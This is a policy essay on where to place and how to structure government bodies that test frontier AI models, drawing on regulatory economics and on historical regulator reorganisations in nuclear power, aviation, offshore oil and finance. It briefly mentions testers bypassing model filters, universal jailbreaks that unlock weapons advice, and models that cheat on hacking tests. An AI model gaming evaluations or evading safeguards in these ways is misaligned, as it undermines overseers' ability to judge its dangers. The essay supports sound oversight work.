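Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains how officials divide their effort among tasks. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) examines how much effort they make. Officials in this model work hard to build a reputation, which may later bring them a promotion or a better job. Outsiders try to judge an official's talent from her results, which also depend on effort and luck. The paper finds that giving an agency several missions weakens officials' incentive to work hard, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is actually pursuing.

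A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an official has n tasks, and her result on each is the sum of her talent, her effort on that task and luck. Talent has variance v across officials, and luck has variance e on each task. Outsiders see the total of her results, and her reward is their estimate of her talent.

One extra unit of effort adds one unit to the total. To find how much this raises the estimate of her talent, divide the covariance of talent and the total by the variance of the total:

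n·v / (n²·v + n·e) = v / (n·v + e)

With v = e = 1, the reward for an extra unit of effort falls from 0.5 with one task to 0.2 with four. A more talented official does better on all four tasks, so outsiders expect even a small difference in talent to change the total a lot, and one extra unit impresses them less. If the cost of effort is half the square of her total effort, she chooses a total of 0.5 with one task and 0.2 with four, which is 0.05 per task if she spreads it evenly.

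The calculation assumes that talent and luck follow bell curves, that the same talent helps with every task, and that luck on one task is independent of luck on the others. It also assumes that outsiders know roughly how much effort to expect. The most important assumption is that the official's reward equals the estimate of their talent, however large the job. If talent instead becomes more valuable in proportion to the number of tasks, the reward for running n tasks is n times as large, and the result reverses.

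| Number of tasks | Reward for extra effort if the official's reward is her estimated talent | Reward for extra effort if it is n times her estimated talent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The last column may describe the head of a large regulator, whose success could lead to a larger job. The middle column probably better fits a specialist whose next employer wants to know how good she is at her work. If every task needed a separate talent and outsiders rewarded the sum of those talents, the figure would stay at 0.5 no matter how many tasks she had. So the number of tasks matters less than what outsiders can learn from the results and how they act on it.

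Publishing a separate score for each task would not help in this example, because outsiders can learn no more about one common talent from four equally noisy scores than from their total. But it would help when outsiders are unsure of an agency's mission. If nobody knows whether an AI agency is trying to find dangers or speed up launches, a quick review with no findings could look like either success or failure.

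Dewatripont and his colleagues also find that specialised officials have stronger incentives, and that a shared profession can give an agency a sense of mission. A broad regulator could therefore get some of the benefit of a single-purpose body by setting up a testing unit whose staff do nothing else and whose promotions depend only on their tests. The regulator might still have less freedom than a separate testing body, since in their model politicians give less autonomy to agencies with several missions.

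### Dividing the evidence to prevent collusion

An official may also agree to hide a finding, perhaps in return for a later job at the company. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that a government can make such deals harder by dividing the regulatory tasks, and the means of monitoring the firm, among several regulators. A single regulator with all the information can offer to hide more of it. Dividing the work gives each regulator less discretion, and competition between them makes it easier for the government to design rules under which regulators don't gain from colluding with the firm.

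The result holds under Laffont and Martimort's assumption that a regulator proposes only "safe" bribery deals, which the firm would accept whatever it privately knows about itself. Separation also has a downside in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort 1999), where two regulators of the same firm reduce the profit it makes from its private information but make the outcome less efficient than a single regulator would. Martimort argues that governments accept this because they have trouble keeping their commitments.

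This is an argument for having more than one tester, not for a single-purpose body. If a small body is the only one that knows what a model can do, it could bury a finding, however narrow its mandate. Several organisations tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so any that kept quiet about a serious weakness would have risked another finding it.

### What a broad body gains

Carrigan developed the theoretical case for combining goals in one agency in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017). He accepts that staff with competing goals are less sure what they should be doing. But if the tasks behind two conflicting goals need close coordination, one agency may still do better than two. He also finds that coordination matters more in the same cases where the confusion does more damage. A serious conflict between two goals is therefore not enough reason to give them to separate agencies.

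The US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates and supervises banks, is an example of this tension. In 2010 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, argued before Congress that supervising banks gave the Fed useful information for setting rates. Critics replied that the Fed might set rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own failures as their supervisor. Both arguments can be true, because close contact with banks gives the Fed this information and also tempts it to protect them.

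A health regulator may already employ people who know which laboratory steps defeat beginners, and staff at a network-defence agency know which weaknesses attackers would use first. A new AI testing body would have to hire or borrow these people. But an existing regulator benefits from their expertise only if its testers talk to them, and managers who keep the two groups apart to avoid conflicts may lose that advantage. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, poor coordination of this kind did more damage at the former US offshore oil regulator than competition between its safety and tax-collecting goals.

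A broad body may also make better trade-offs. A single-purpose tester has more to fear from missing a dangerous model than from delaying a safe one that hospitals need. An agency responsible for both AI safety and hospitals would see both harms. This matters most for a body with approval power, because it has to weigh the two harms itself. A body that only reports findings can leave that judgment to someone else, and it may be more useful if it does, because readers will know that it hasn't softened a finding to avoid a delay.

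A broad regulator should also have more bargaining power. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that falls out with a small testing body loses little. The Cyberspace Administration of China also oversees data protection and network security, so a company that refuses to cooperate on one subject must expect to deal with the same officials on another. But an agency that wants several things from a company might test its models less strictly in exchange for something else it wants.

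The last advantage of a broad regulator is a lower risk of capture, in which an agency's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees. A body that deals with only a few developers, such as the five that have agreements with CAISI, relies on them for access and much of its technical knowledge, and its staff may hope to work for them. A regulator that also oversees banks and hospitals hears from companies with other interests. Banks, for example, may want access to the best models, but they also want their networks to be safe from attacks by those models.

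This argument depends on how many industries an agency deals with, and an agency with a single goal can still deal with many. A body set up to prevent cyberattacks, for example, would work with electricity companies, banks and software firms as well as AI developers. Covering many industries also helps less if the AI team inside a large regulator spends all its time with the same five companies, or if AI companies have more money and political influence than the other companies it regulates.

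### What the scores of 144 agencies show

Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies in his dissertation to see whether combining goals makes a measurable difference. He used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office ran under President George W. Bush. Between 2002 and 2008, budget officials and the agencies together assessed nearly every federal programme. Each programme's score included a rating from 0 to 100 for how well it achieved its goals. Carrigan averaged these ratings for each agency, giving more weight to programmes with more funding.

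He counted an agency as mixed if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants or research.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation mixed with other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than the other two groups together. After Carrigan adjusted for agencies' funding and political leanings, the gap was 9.5 points, or about 20 percent of the average mixed agency's score. The standard error of that estimate was 3.6 points, so the data are consistent with a true gap of about 2 to 17 points. The gap was nearly identical when he compared agencies within the same department.

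Mixed agencies did about equally badly on both kinds of work, averaging 49.0 for regulation and 48.2 for everything else. If regulators generally neglected safety in favour of their other goals, the regulatory score would probably be lower. The pattern looks more like the general loss of effort in the career-concerns model. But opposite failures in different agencies could cancel out in the averages. PART also rated only written goals, so its scores are unlikely to show the neglect of unmeasured work that Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict.

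Confusion among staff explains only a little of the gap. In government surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29 percent of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals, compared with 32 percent in other agencies. Adjusting for this difference reduced the gap from 9.5 to 8.2 points. When Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, how well staff understood this connection made almost no difference.

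Having several functions does not always seem to be harmful, either. Carrigan tested six other kinds of mixture, such as combining research or loans with other programmes, and found clearly worse performance only in agencies that provided services directly. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), does find that agencies with more programmes perform worse, but attributes this largely to agencies having to support and restrain the same people or companies. For someone designing a testing body, checking for that conflict is more useful than counting programmes.

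PART scores are an imperfect measure of performance. They are comparable across agencies, and more than one person reviewed them, but an agency can score well by meeting easy goals while doing little for the public. Politics also seems to have affected the scores. More conservative agencies scored higher, and a difference in political leaning about as large as that between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to an 11-point difference in scores. The political effect was therefore at least as large as the effect of mixing functions. Carrigan adjusted for it using surveys of experts on how liberal or conservative each agency was, but such adjustments are never perfect.

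The comparison also can't show that mixing functions caused the low scores. Congress may give several functions to one agency because the problem is messy, and a messy problem would be hard for two agencies as well. The comparison included only 11 pure regulators, so a few unusual agencies could easily account for their high average. Most importantly for AI, the scores are weak evidence of how well an agency prevents rare disasters, since a regulator could meet all its targets for years before failing to prevent one.

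In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Carrigan accepts that regulators with mixed mandates do worse on average, but argues that combining goals can still be better than separating them. He argues that the outcome also depends on how closely the tasks must be coordinated, how the agency organises itself, what politicians want and how conditions in the industry change. Worse average performance is therefore a reason to be suspicious of a mixed mandate, but not enough to decide any particular case.

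### A body that both promotes AI and tests it

A body that both promoted the AI industry and tested its models would meet Biber's two conditions for neglect. Ministers can measure promotion by new AI companies, investment and product launches, but nobody can count the dangers that testing missed, and the two goals conflict whenever a worrying test result would delay a launch. The body would also have to support and restrain the same few developers, the combination that Carrigan's 2018 article singles out.

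The neglect might be very hard to see, because a short, superficial test would produce a clean result, satisfy the developer and keep the launch on schedule. An official could neglect the testing without hiding anything, just by deciding that two weeks of elicitation were enough.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to this combination, but its enforcement powers are too new to show whether promoting AI makes it a weaker supervisor.

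Some help for developers fits well with testing. When a tester explains how an attack got past a filter, the developer can repair the filter, and the tester learns what a good repair looks like. It would make sense for the testing body to keep that work and for another body to handle targets for investment, exports or adoption.

If a government wants one agency to do both jobs, it can at least give the testers their own managers and judge them only on the quality of their tests. Carrigan warns that separating missions inside an organisation can lead to coordination failures, but testers need little coordination with people who promote exports. The government could also pay another team to retest a few models each year with more time and deeper access. Superiors could then judge the testers' work, which is the hardest to measure, by how often the second team finds dangerous abilities that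 the first one missed.

### A body that tests only cyber risk

A government could create a testing body just for hacking, the one danger that the benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers. Under the career-concerns model, this should produce strong incentives, because outsiders would know what the body was for and could judge its staff on a single kind of work. Hacking is also easier to measure than many other dangers. Testers can see whether a model gets into a test network, whereas tests for help with biological weapons have to rely on harmless stand-ins. A small testing budget or a model that cheats can still distort the results of hacking tests.

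A body that tested for both hacking and biological risks might come to focus on hacking, especially if its managers judged its work by the number of vulnerabilities it found. Leaving biology out of the mandate would protect the cyber work from competition, but the biological testing would not get done unless another body took it on.

Cyber and biological testing are also much easier to combine than testing and promotion. Neither requires the agency to support the developers it is examining, and a worrying result in one doesn't count as a failure in the other. Much of the work is the same, such as negotiating access to models and getting past their filters. A universal jailbreak that a cyber team finds may also make a model give advice on weapons, and a cyber-only body would have no particular reason to check.

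A narrow mandate could also go out of date. If officials set up a body to test only for hacking because it is the most visible danger this year, next year's model may be more worrying for its autonomous behaviour. Carrigan's book says that one advantage of agencies with several goals is that they can cope with changing conditions, and frontier models change faster than most things governments regulate.

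On balance, the theory supports a body whose only goal is to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but whose mandate covers several kinds of danger. Its biologists and hackers can specialise and have separate managers while sharing model access and elicitation tools. The best argument for a cyber-only body is secrecy, since an intelligence agency may know attack methods that it won't share with a civilian tester. A government that chooses a cyber-only body for that reason should require it to pass on any jailbreak it finds, and should name the team that has to test what else the jailbreak unlocks.

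## What happened when regulators were split or merged

The theory favours giving safety work to a body with no duty to promote the industry. Since 1974 governments have tried this with nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and Britain has merged its financial regulators and then split them. Nobody designed these changes as experiments, and most came soon after a disaster. They still suggest that a reorganisation often changes less than its supporters hoped.

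### Nuclear power in the United States

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and also decided whether the plants were safe. In 1956 its chairman told Congress he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a new kind of reactor near Detroit, although the AEC had not finished reviewing it. The AEC's advisory committee on safety thought there was too little information to conclude the reactor could run safely, but the AEC issued the construction permit anyway (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026).

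By the early 1970s, neither utilities nor opponents of nuclear power trusted the AEC. Utilities waited an average of 37 months for a construction permit in 1970, up from 13 months in 1966, while the caseload had grown sixfold and the staff by only half. Opponents could cite 135 days of hearings on emergency cooling systems, which revealed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. They could also cite a plan to store radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine, which ended in embarrassment when outside scientists' objections proved right. A short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's safety work, describes both episodes.

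Congress split the AEC in October 1974. Research and promotion went to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and licensing went to the NRC. The NRC opened 100 days after the law was signed, going by the dates in Wellock and Boyle (2025), *Atomic Fission*. Safety was one motive for the split, but President Nixon had also asked Congress, after the Arab oil embargo, for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably to license them faster.

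The new agency, the NRC, did the same licensing and rule-making that the AEC's regulatory staff had done for two decades. According to the NRC, the important difference was that it had the final word on safety, which made it harder for people who wanted to develop reactors to override it.

In March 1979, four years after the split, about half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found the NRC too preoccupied with licensing to put safety first. One NRC commissioner told the inquiry that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". NRC staff could label a safety problem "generic", meaning that several plants shared it, and then license a plant without solving it.

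The NRC changed more after the accident than it had after the split. It stationed two resident inspectors at every plant and began collecting operating data systematically. Under the same basic mandate, it issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The increase in fines reflects stricter enforcement, but it doesn't show that plants became safer. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that the stream of new requirements distracted them from running their plants safely.

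Any effect of the 1974 law is hard to find in the later figures. American reactors ran just over 60 percent of the time in the 1980s and were passing 90 percent by 2000, all under the same single-purpose regulator. Plants also took longer to license after the split, but a 1971 court ruling had already added about two years of environmental review, construction costs were rising, and the Three Mile Island accident stopped new operating licences until February 1980.

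### Aviation in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had a duty to promote the industry it regulated. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades after a fire broke out in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had packed old oxygen generators badly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed both the contractor and the FAA. After a fire in 1988, the board had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in such holds, and the FAA had declined. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had suggested recertifying ValuJet, a fast-growing budget airline.

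That October, Congress removed the promotion of air commerce from the FAA's mandate and made safety its highest priority, but moved no staff to a new agency. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text said they did not intend the change to affect the FAA's organisation or functions and were responding to a public perception of conflict. The FAA is still required by law to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

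By the industry's and the FAA's own count, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent over the next decade or so. Other changes explain this better than the edit to the statute. In 1998 the FAA required fire detection and suppression in cargo holds. Around the same time it joined airlines, manufacturers and unions in a programme that studied past accidents and agreed on fixes, and airlines installed better systems to warn pilots at risk of flying into the ground. The joint programme depended on the regulator working closely with the industry, so we can't simply credit separation for the improvement.

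The new wording also did not end the FAA's habit of deferring to airlines. In 2008 two FAA inspectors told Congress that their supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying aircraft after the airline reported missing required checks for cracks. Southwest had missed the checks on 46 aircraft. For several years the FAA had been calling the airlines its customers.

### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from those leases and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. Environmental staff told the department's investigators that several managers had changed or played down the staff's findings to speed up drilling.

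The department began breaking up MMS within a month. It gave the revenue work to a separate office, and in October 2011 it divided the rest between a leasing bureau and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). The Obama administration wanted to remove what the Associated Press (2026) described as the old agency's complex and sometimes conflicting missions.

More than five years after the spill, BSEE was still investigating accidents under policies written between 2003 and 2010, according to *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Earlier inquiries had criticised those policies for lacking detailed requirements for planning an investigation or documenting evidence. The bureau had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine, so its officials thought that similar violations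 could bring different penalties. It also had no way to combine its accident investigations to look for trends.

BSEE reversed one of its reforms in February 2015, when it put its field-based environmental staff back under the regional directors. It had made them report to headquarters in 2011 so that regional managers could not sideline them. The head of the environmental division told GAO that he did not know why BSEE had changed back.

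BSEE had funding for 22 environmental posts in the Gulf region, but 8 were empty at the end of fiscal 2014 because the deputy director had not authorised hiring. A year later, the bureau had $7.1 million of unspent environmental funds. The region aimed to do on-site environmental checks at 10 percent of facilities but, according to GAO, reached less than 1 percent. BSEE responded to the audit by calling the move from a decentralised field organisation to national direction "a significant cultural shift", as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2016). This is probably right, and it means much of the old organisation had survived inside the new one.

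The bureau also failed to use the expertise it had inherited. Its headquarters spent several years developing a method for choosing the riskiest platforms to inspect, then halted its pilot in 2016 because the risk model and the inspection instructions were poor. GAO reported that headquarters had not properly consulted regional staff with long experience of similar inspections, who could have found the faults earlier.

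BSEE eventually improved. GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government programmes in 2017 and removed it in 2021, as Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021) records. By then the bureau was nearly ten years old and, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, had carried out more than 180 reform actions.

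GAO audited procedures, staffing and targets, so these results don't show whether offshore drilling became safer. If it did, several other things could have caused it. The department also tightened its rules on controlling wells and required companies to run safety management systems. It banned deepwater drilling for several months in 2010, and a fall in the oil price from 2014 discouraged drilling.

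In 2026 the Department of the Interior put the leasing and safety bureaus back together. Its order of 10 July, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that the disaster resulted mainly from companies' operational failures, and that having two bureaus meant duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff. The companies were at fault, but a safety regulator exists to catch such failures, so their fault doesn't show that the organisation of MMS was harmless.

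The complaint about coordination is stronger. An outside review, reported by Petroleum News, had supported keeping BSEE separate but warned that the two bureaus still depended on each other and needed a way to take disagreements to senior managers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argued that poor coordination had been a bigger problem at MMS than conflicting goals. If that is right, dividing the work between two bureaus was an odd way to fix it.

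The Department of the Interior kept revenue collection out of the merger, citing the need to avoid conflicts of interest. Two administrations that disagreed about the rest of the break-up therefore both accepted that the people who collect oil money should not police the drilling. The merger's effects will be hard to judge because both bureaus had already lost scores of employees (Northey and Stevenson, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, 2026). Leading Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026).

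### Nuclear power in Japan

Japan's industry ministry promoted nuclear power and also housed the agency that regulated it, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the plant.

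In September 2012 the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry. Most of its first staff came from NISA. To weaken their old loyalties, the law restricted their return to the ministries that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions for the first five years. In 2014 the NRA also absorbed a separate organisation of technical specialists, which gave it more in-house expertise.

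The NRA has been willing to delay reactor restarts. Officials had suggested that safety reviews might take about six months, but the first reactor to pass restarted in August 2015, two years after its owner applied. By the end of 2024 utilities had restarted 14 reactors, compared with 54 in operation before the accident. In November 2024 the NRA formally refused a restart for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it. International experts who visited in 2016 credited the NRA with independence but urged it to improve its inspections and its staff's skills.

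Of the nuclear, aviation and oil cases, Japan's offers the best evidence that a separate regulator will refuse approval. But the NRA also had much tougher rules to apply than NISA did, and its July 2013 standards covered existing plants as well as new ones. Courts and local governors also kept some reactors closed for their own reasons. We don't know what NISA would have decided about Tsuruga 2 under the new standards and the same public scrutiny.

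### Merging and splitting in finance

Britain began by merging its financial regulators. Two banks supervised by the Bank of England, BCCI and Barings, had collapsed in the 1990s, and financial companies were increasingly selling banking, insurance and investments together. In 1997 the government announced a single regulator, soon named the Financial Services Authority (FSA). It took over banking supervision the following year and received its full powers in December 2001.

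In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended on short-term borrowing. The FSA's internal auditors found that the bank's supervisors had kept poor records and that three heads of department had been responsible for it in under three years. For part of that time, a department that dealt mostly with insurers supervised the bank. A merged regulator employs experts on every kind of firm, but it still has to assign the right experts to each firm.

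The government had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland a year later. In its report on that failure, the FSA admitted that only one of the 61 major topics its board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the financial soundness of banks. The FSA had focused much of its attention on how firms treated their customers. This resembles the neglect that the multitask theory predicts, since customers complain when they are mis-sold an insurance policy, but a bank can weaken for years without prompting complaints.

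In April 2013 the government divided the FSA's work between two main bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England group, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and how markets operate. British banks now hold far more capital than they did in 2007, but the split may not explain the increase, because new international standards raised capital requirements in other countries too.

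The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had a narrower mandate than its predecessor, but it too missed a company's failure. London Capital & Finance, which had sold high-risk bonds to the public, collapsed in 2019 owing £237 million to about 11,600 investors. An independent inquiry found that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively.

The FSA was part of an international trend towards merging financial supervisors, and the first broad comparison of countries supported it. Čihák and Podpiera (2006), in *Is One Watchdog Better than Three?*, measured the quality of supervision by how well countries complied with international standards for banking, insurance and securities supervision. Outside experts assess compliance by checking such things as a supervisor's legal powers, its independence and how it inspects firms. Countries with a single supervisor for all three industries supervised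 insurance and securities better, and quality was more consistent across industries. A plausible reason is that a merged agency can apply methods developed for banks to industries that used to have weaker supervisors.

The paper did not report a similar improvement for banks, whose failures do the most damage. It came out the year before the run on Northern Rock, and it measured compliance with standards, which may differ from the ability to prevent a crisis. Countries also choose whether to merge their supervisors, and those that did may already have been investing more in supervision.

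The 2008 financial crisis did not clearly show whether one regulator works better than several. The United States had several federal bank regulators and Britain had one, and both countries had to rescue large banks. Canada, like Britain, had a single agency supervising the soundness of banks and insurers, and none of its big banks failed.

The British split is compatible with the evidence for integration. Llewellyn (2005) distinguishes "integrated" agencies, which supervise the soundness of all kinds of financial firm, from "unified" ones, which also regulate how those firms treat their customers. By this definition, the FSA was unified and the Prudential Regulation Authority is integrated. In 2013 the government separated the supervision of soundness from the regulation of how firms treat customers, but kept the supervision of banks and insurers together.

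Britain also returned banking supervision to the central bank, which had lost it in 1998. Both changes were responses to failures under the previous arrangement. According to Melecky and Podpiera's *Placing Bank Supervision in the Central Bank* (2015), separate agencies may provide more checks and balances, but a central bank that supervises individual banks can use that work to protect the whole financial system.

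### Why disasters make reorganisations look effective

Most of these governments acted after something had gone badly wrong, so a simple comparison of before and after is misleading. Suppose each regulator has a 5 percent chance of a disaster in any year, whatever its structure, and the government splits every regulator that has one. All the split regulators had a disaster in the year before, but on average only 5 percent will have one in the year after. Splitting them would appear to have cut disasters by 95 percent even though it had no effect.

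Waiting longer provides limited evidence of whether a split worked. A regulator with a 5 percent annual risk of disaster has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.95¹⁰). If the split halved the risk, the chance would be 78 percent. Ten years without a disaster is therefore only 1.3 times as likely if the split worked, and by then the rules, the technology and the industry will also have changed.

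The inquiries have a similar problem. After a disaster, investigators look hard at the agency that failed, and if it had conflicting goals they will probably find them. Nobody holds an inquiry into an agency that has the same conflict but has had no accident. We would need to study both kinds of agency to learn how dangerous the conflict is, so Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies is useful despite its weak measure of performance.

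Two kinds of evidence hold up fairly well against these objections. One is a detailed audit of a regulator's work, which doesn't depend on how many accidents happened, such as GAO's finding that BSEE was using the old procedures. The other is a decision against the industry's interests, such as the NRA's refusal to let Tsuruga 2 restart. This evidence suggests that separation can give safety officials the final say, but doesn't by itself change how they work. An accident or a persistent director may do more to change that.

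Governments also tend to mix promotion back into safety regulation as the disaster recedes. In 2023 Parliament gave both British financial regulators a secondary objective of supporting growth and competitiveness. Japan moved its limit on the working life of reactors into a law that the industry ministry administers, over the objection of one of the NRA's five commissioners. Longstreth and colleagues describe how the NRC adopted a mission statement about "enabling" the safe use of nuclear power in January 2025, after Congress told it not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. There is a reasonable argument for each change, since a regulator that ignores an industry's benefits can do real harm, but a government that separates safety from promotion should not expect the separation to be permanent.

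### What this means for AI testing

Of the drawbacks of reorganising regulators, the delay between the decision to reorganise and the start of the new arrangement is the most likely to be worse for AI.

| Reorganisation | Decision | Start | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEC split | Law signed, October 1974 | January 1975 | 100 days |
| MMS broken up | Order issued, May 2010 | October 2011 | 16 months |
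| NISA replaced | Cabinet decision, August 2011 | September 2012 | 13 months |
| FSA created | Announcement, May 1997 | Full powers, December 2001 | 4 years 6 months |
| FSA split | Announcement, June 2010 | April 2013 | 2 years 9 months |

The old agencies kept working in the meantime. The dates are also not perfectly comparable, because Congress had debated the AEC's future before the president signed the law. But even 100 days would be a long time in AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Claude Mythos Preview. A testing body that spent 16 months arranging offices, contracts and security clearances could miss several generations of models, or test them with staff who were mainly worried about their next job.

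Old procedures are also a greater danger in AI than in oil regulation. A six-year-old guide to investigating an oil platform is probably still partly useful because the platform has not changed much, while a method of that age for testing a frontier model would be almost worthless. But AI testers have to rewrite their methods constantly, so bad habits may have less time to become established than they did at MMS. This could make a testing body easier to reform than an oil regulator, as long as its leaders want to reform it.

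The staff are harder to replace than the procedures. Few people outside the agency Japan had just abolished knew how to inspect a reactor, so Japan filled the NRA largely with that agency's staff. A government that reorganised its AI testers would face the same problem, and some testers might leave for a developer. It therefore makes sense to keep the team together and change its managers, its promotion criteria and the person who signs off its findings. BSEE's failed inspection pilot is a reason to let experienced testers review any new method before headquarters adopts it.

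These cases favour leaving industry promotion out of a testing body's mandate from the start, when the body has few habits to undo and nobody has built a career on promotion. This is an inference from how slow and incomplete the later separations were. None of the cases tests it directly, because every government was reorganising existing agencies.

The British example suggests separating the goals of an existing mixed agency while keeping its technical work together. The Prudential Regulation Authority still supervises both banks and insurers. Similarly, an AI testing body could keep its cyber and biology teams while another agency took over industrial policy.

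Separate agencies also have to coordinate. If one tests models and another decides whether to act, they need to agree in advance who can demand a retest and who settles disagreements about how serious a finding is. BSEE and the leasing bureau had years between lease sales to work out such arrangements, while an AI agency might have only days before a launch.

Governments could also learn more from reorganising AI testers than they did from any of these cases. An AI testing body can keep a copy of a model, with the developer's permission, and test it again, whereas a nuclear regulator can't repeat a decade to see whether another agency would have prevented an accident. Before a reorganisation, the old team could examine a few models and record what it found, how long it took and what access it had. The new team could then examine the same models without seeing the results. Planting some weaknesses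 in the models would help show whether both teams miss the same things. Within weeks, the comparison would show whether the new body had lost the ability to find dangerous capabilities in the move, though it would reveal little about whether the body could resist pressure from a minister.

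## Choosing a place in government and sharing work with other agencies

A testing body with a single goal still needs a host organisation in government. The choice of host determines who hires its staff, who clears its reports and which minister defends it when a developer complains. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed at least five different hosts, often for much the same tests. None of their bills had become law by November, and any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

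The main options are a new standalone agency, a unit in a standards or science department, a security agency, an existing regulator, and a small tester that works for many regulators.

### A new standalone agency

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their September proposal would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In the Senate that same month, opponents blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board.

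Congress could give a new agency any legal power, including the power to approve models, without giving it a duty to promote the industry. But the agency would start without security clearances, classified computers or officials in other departments who owe it favours. A new department would at least have a secretary in the cabinet, while a small board might have nobody senior to defend its budget. The president might also still be able to dismiss the board's members.

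Spain's experience shows roughly how long it takes to set up a new agency. EU countries had to choose national authorities to enforce the AI Act, and Spain created a new one, AESIA. The government approved its statute in August 2023, and it started work in June 2024. That is fairly quick, but AESIA mostly supervises how companies use AI, for instance to screen job applicants. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so AESIA did not have to recruit people who can test whether those models could help someone make weapons.

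Companies normally go on releasing models while the government recruits its testers. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would make developers wait instead, so they would press for the agency to open quickly, whether or not it was ready. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by holding up appointments.

### A unit in a standards or science department

CAISI and UK AISI both began as units inside existing government departments. This is the quickest arrangement because the host already has offices, lawyers and a payroll. Developers may also find it easier to show an unreleased model to a body that writes measurement standards than to one that issues fines. But such units usually have no power over companies, and their departments often exist to help industry grow.

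Congress has considered several ways to keep the work in the Commerce Department. Transformer described the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, as moving CAISI out of NIST. The draft itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, only requires the commerce secretary to establish the centre, without specifying where in the department. A secretary could give it a separate office or leave it in NIST.

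The draft would also give the centre's director 27 duties, including evaluating American and foreign AI systems, developing tools for labelling AI-generated content, and listing the occupations that most need training in AI. The centre would have to speed up the adoption of AI as well as measure the risks to national security. Wherever the secretary placed the centre, these duties would broaden its mandate in a way that is risky according to the multitask theory.

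A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would keep the centre in NIST. Transformer reported that it calls for a study of moving the centre out, but under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the secretary "may" conduct one but does not have to. The study would compare only locations within the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers had discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth. The Energy Department already has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The bill explicitly gives the centre's director no regulatory or enforcement authority.

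Obernolte and Trahan then proposed a third arrangement in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules and license outside auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's release or the developer's internal use of it on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would last 45 days.

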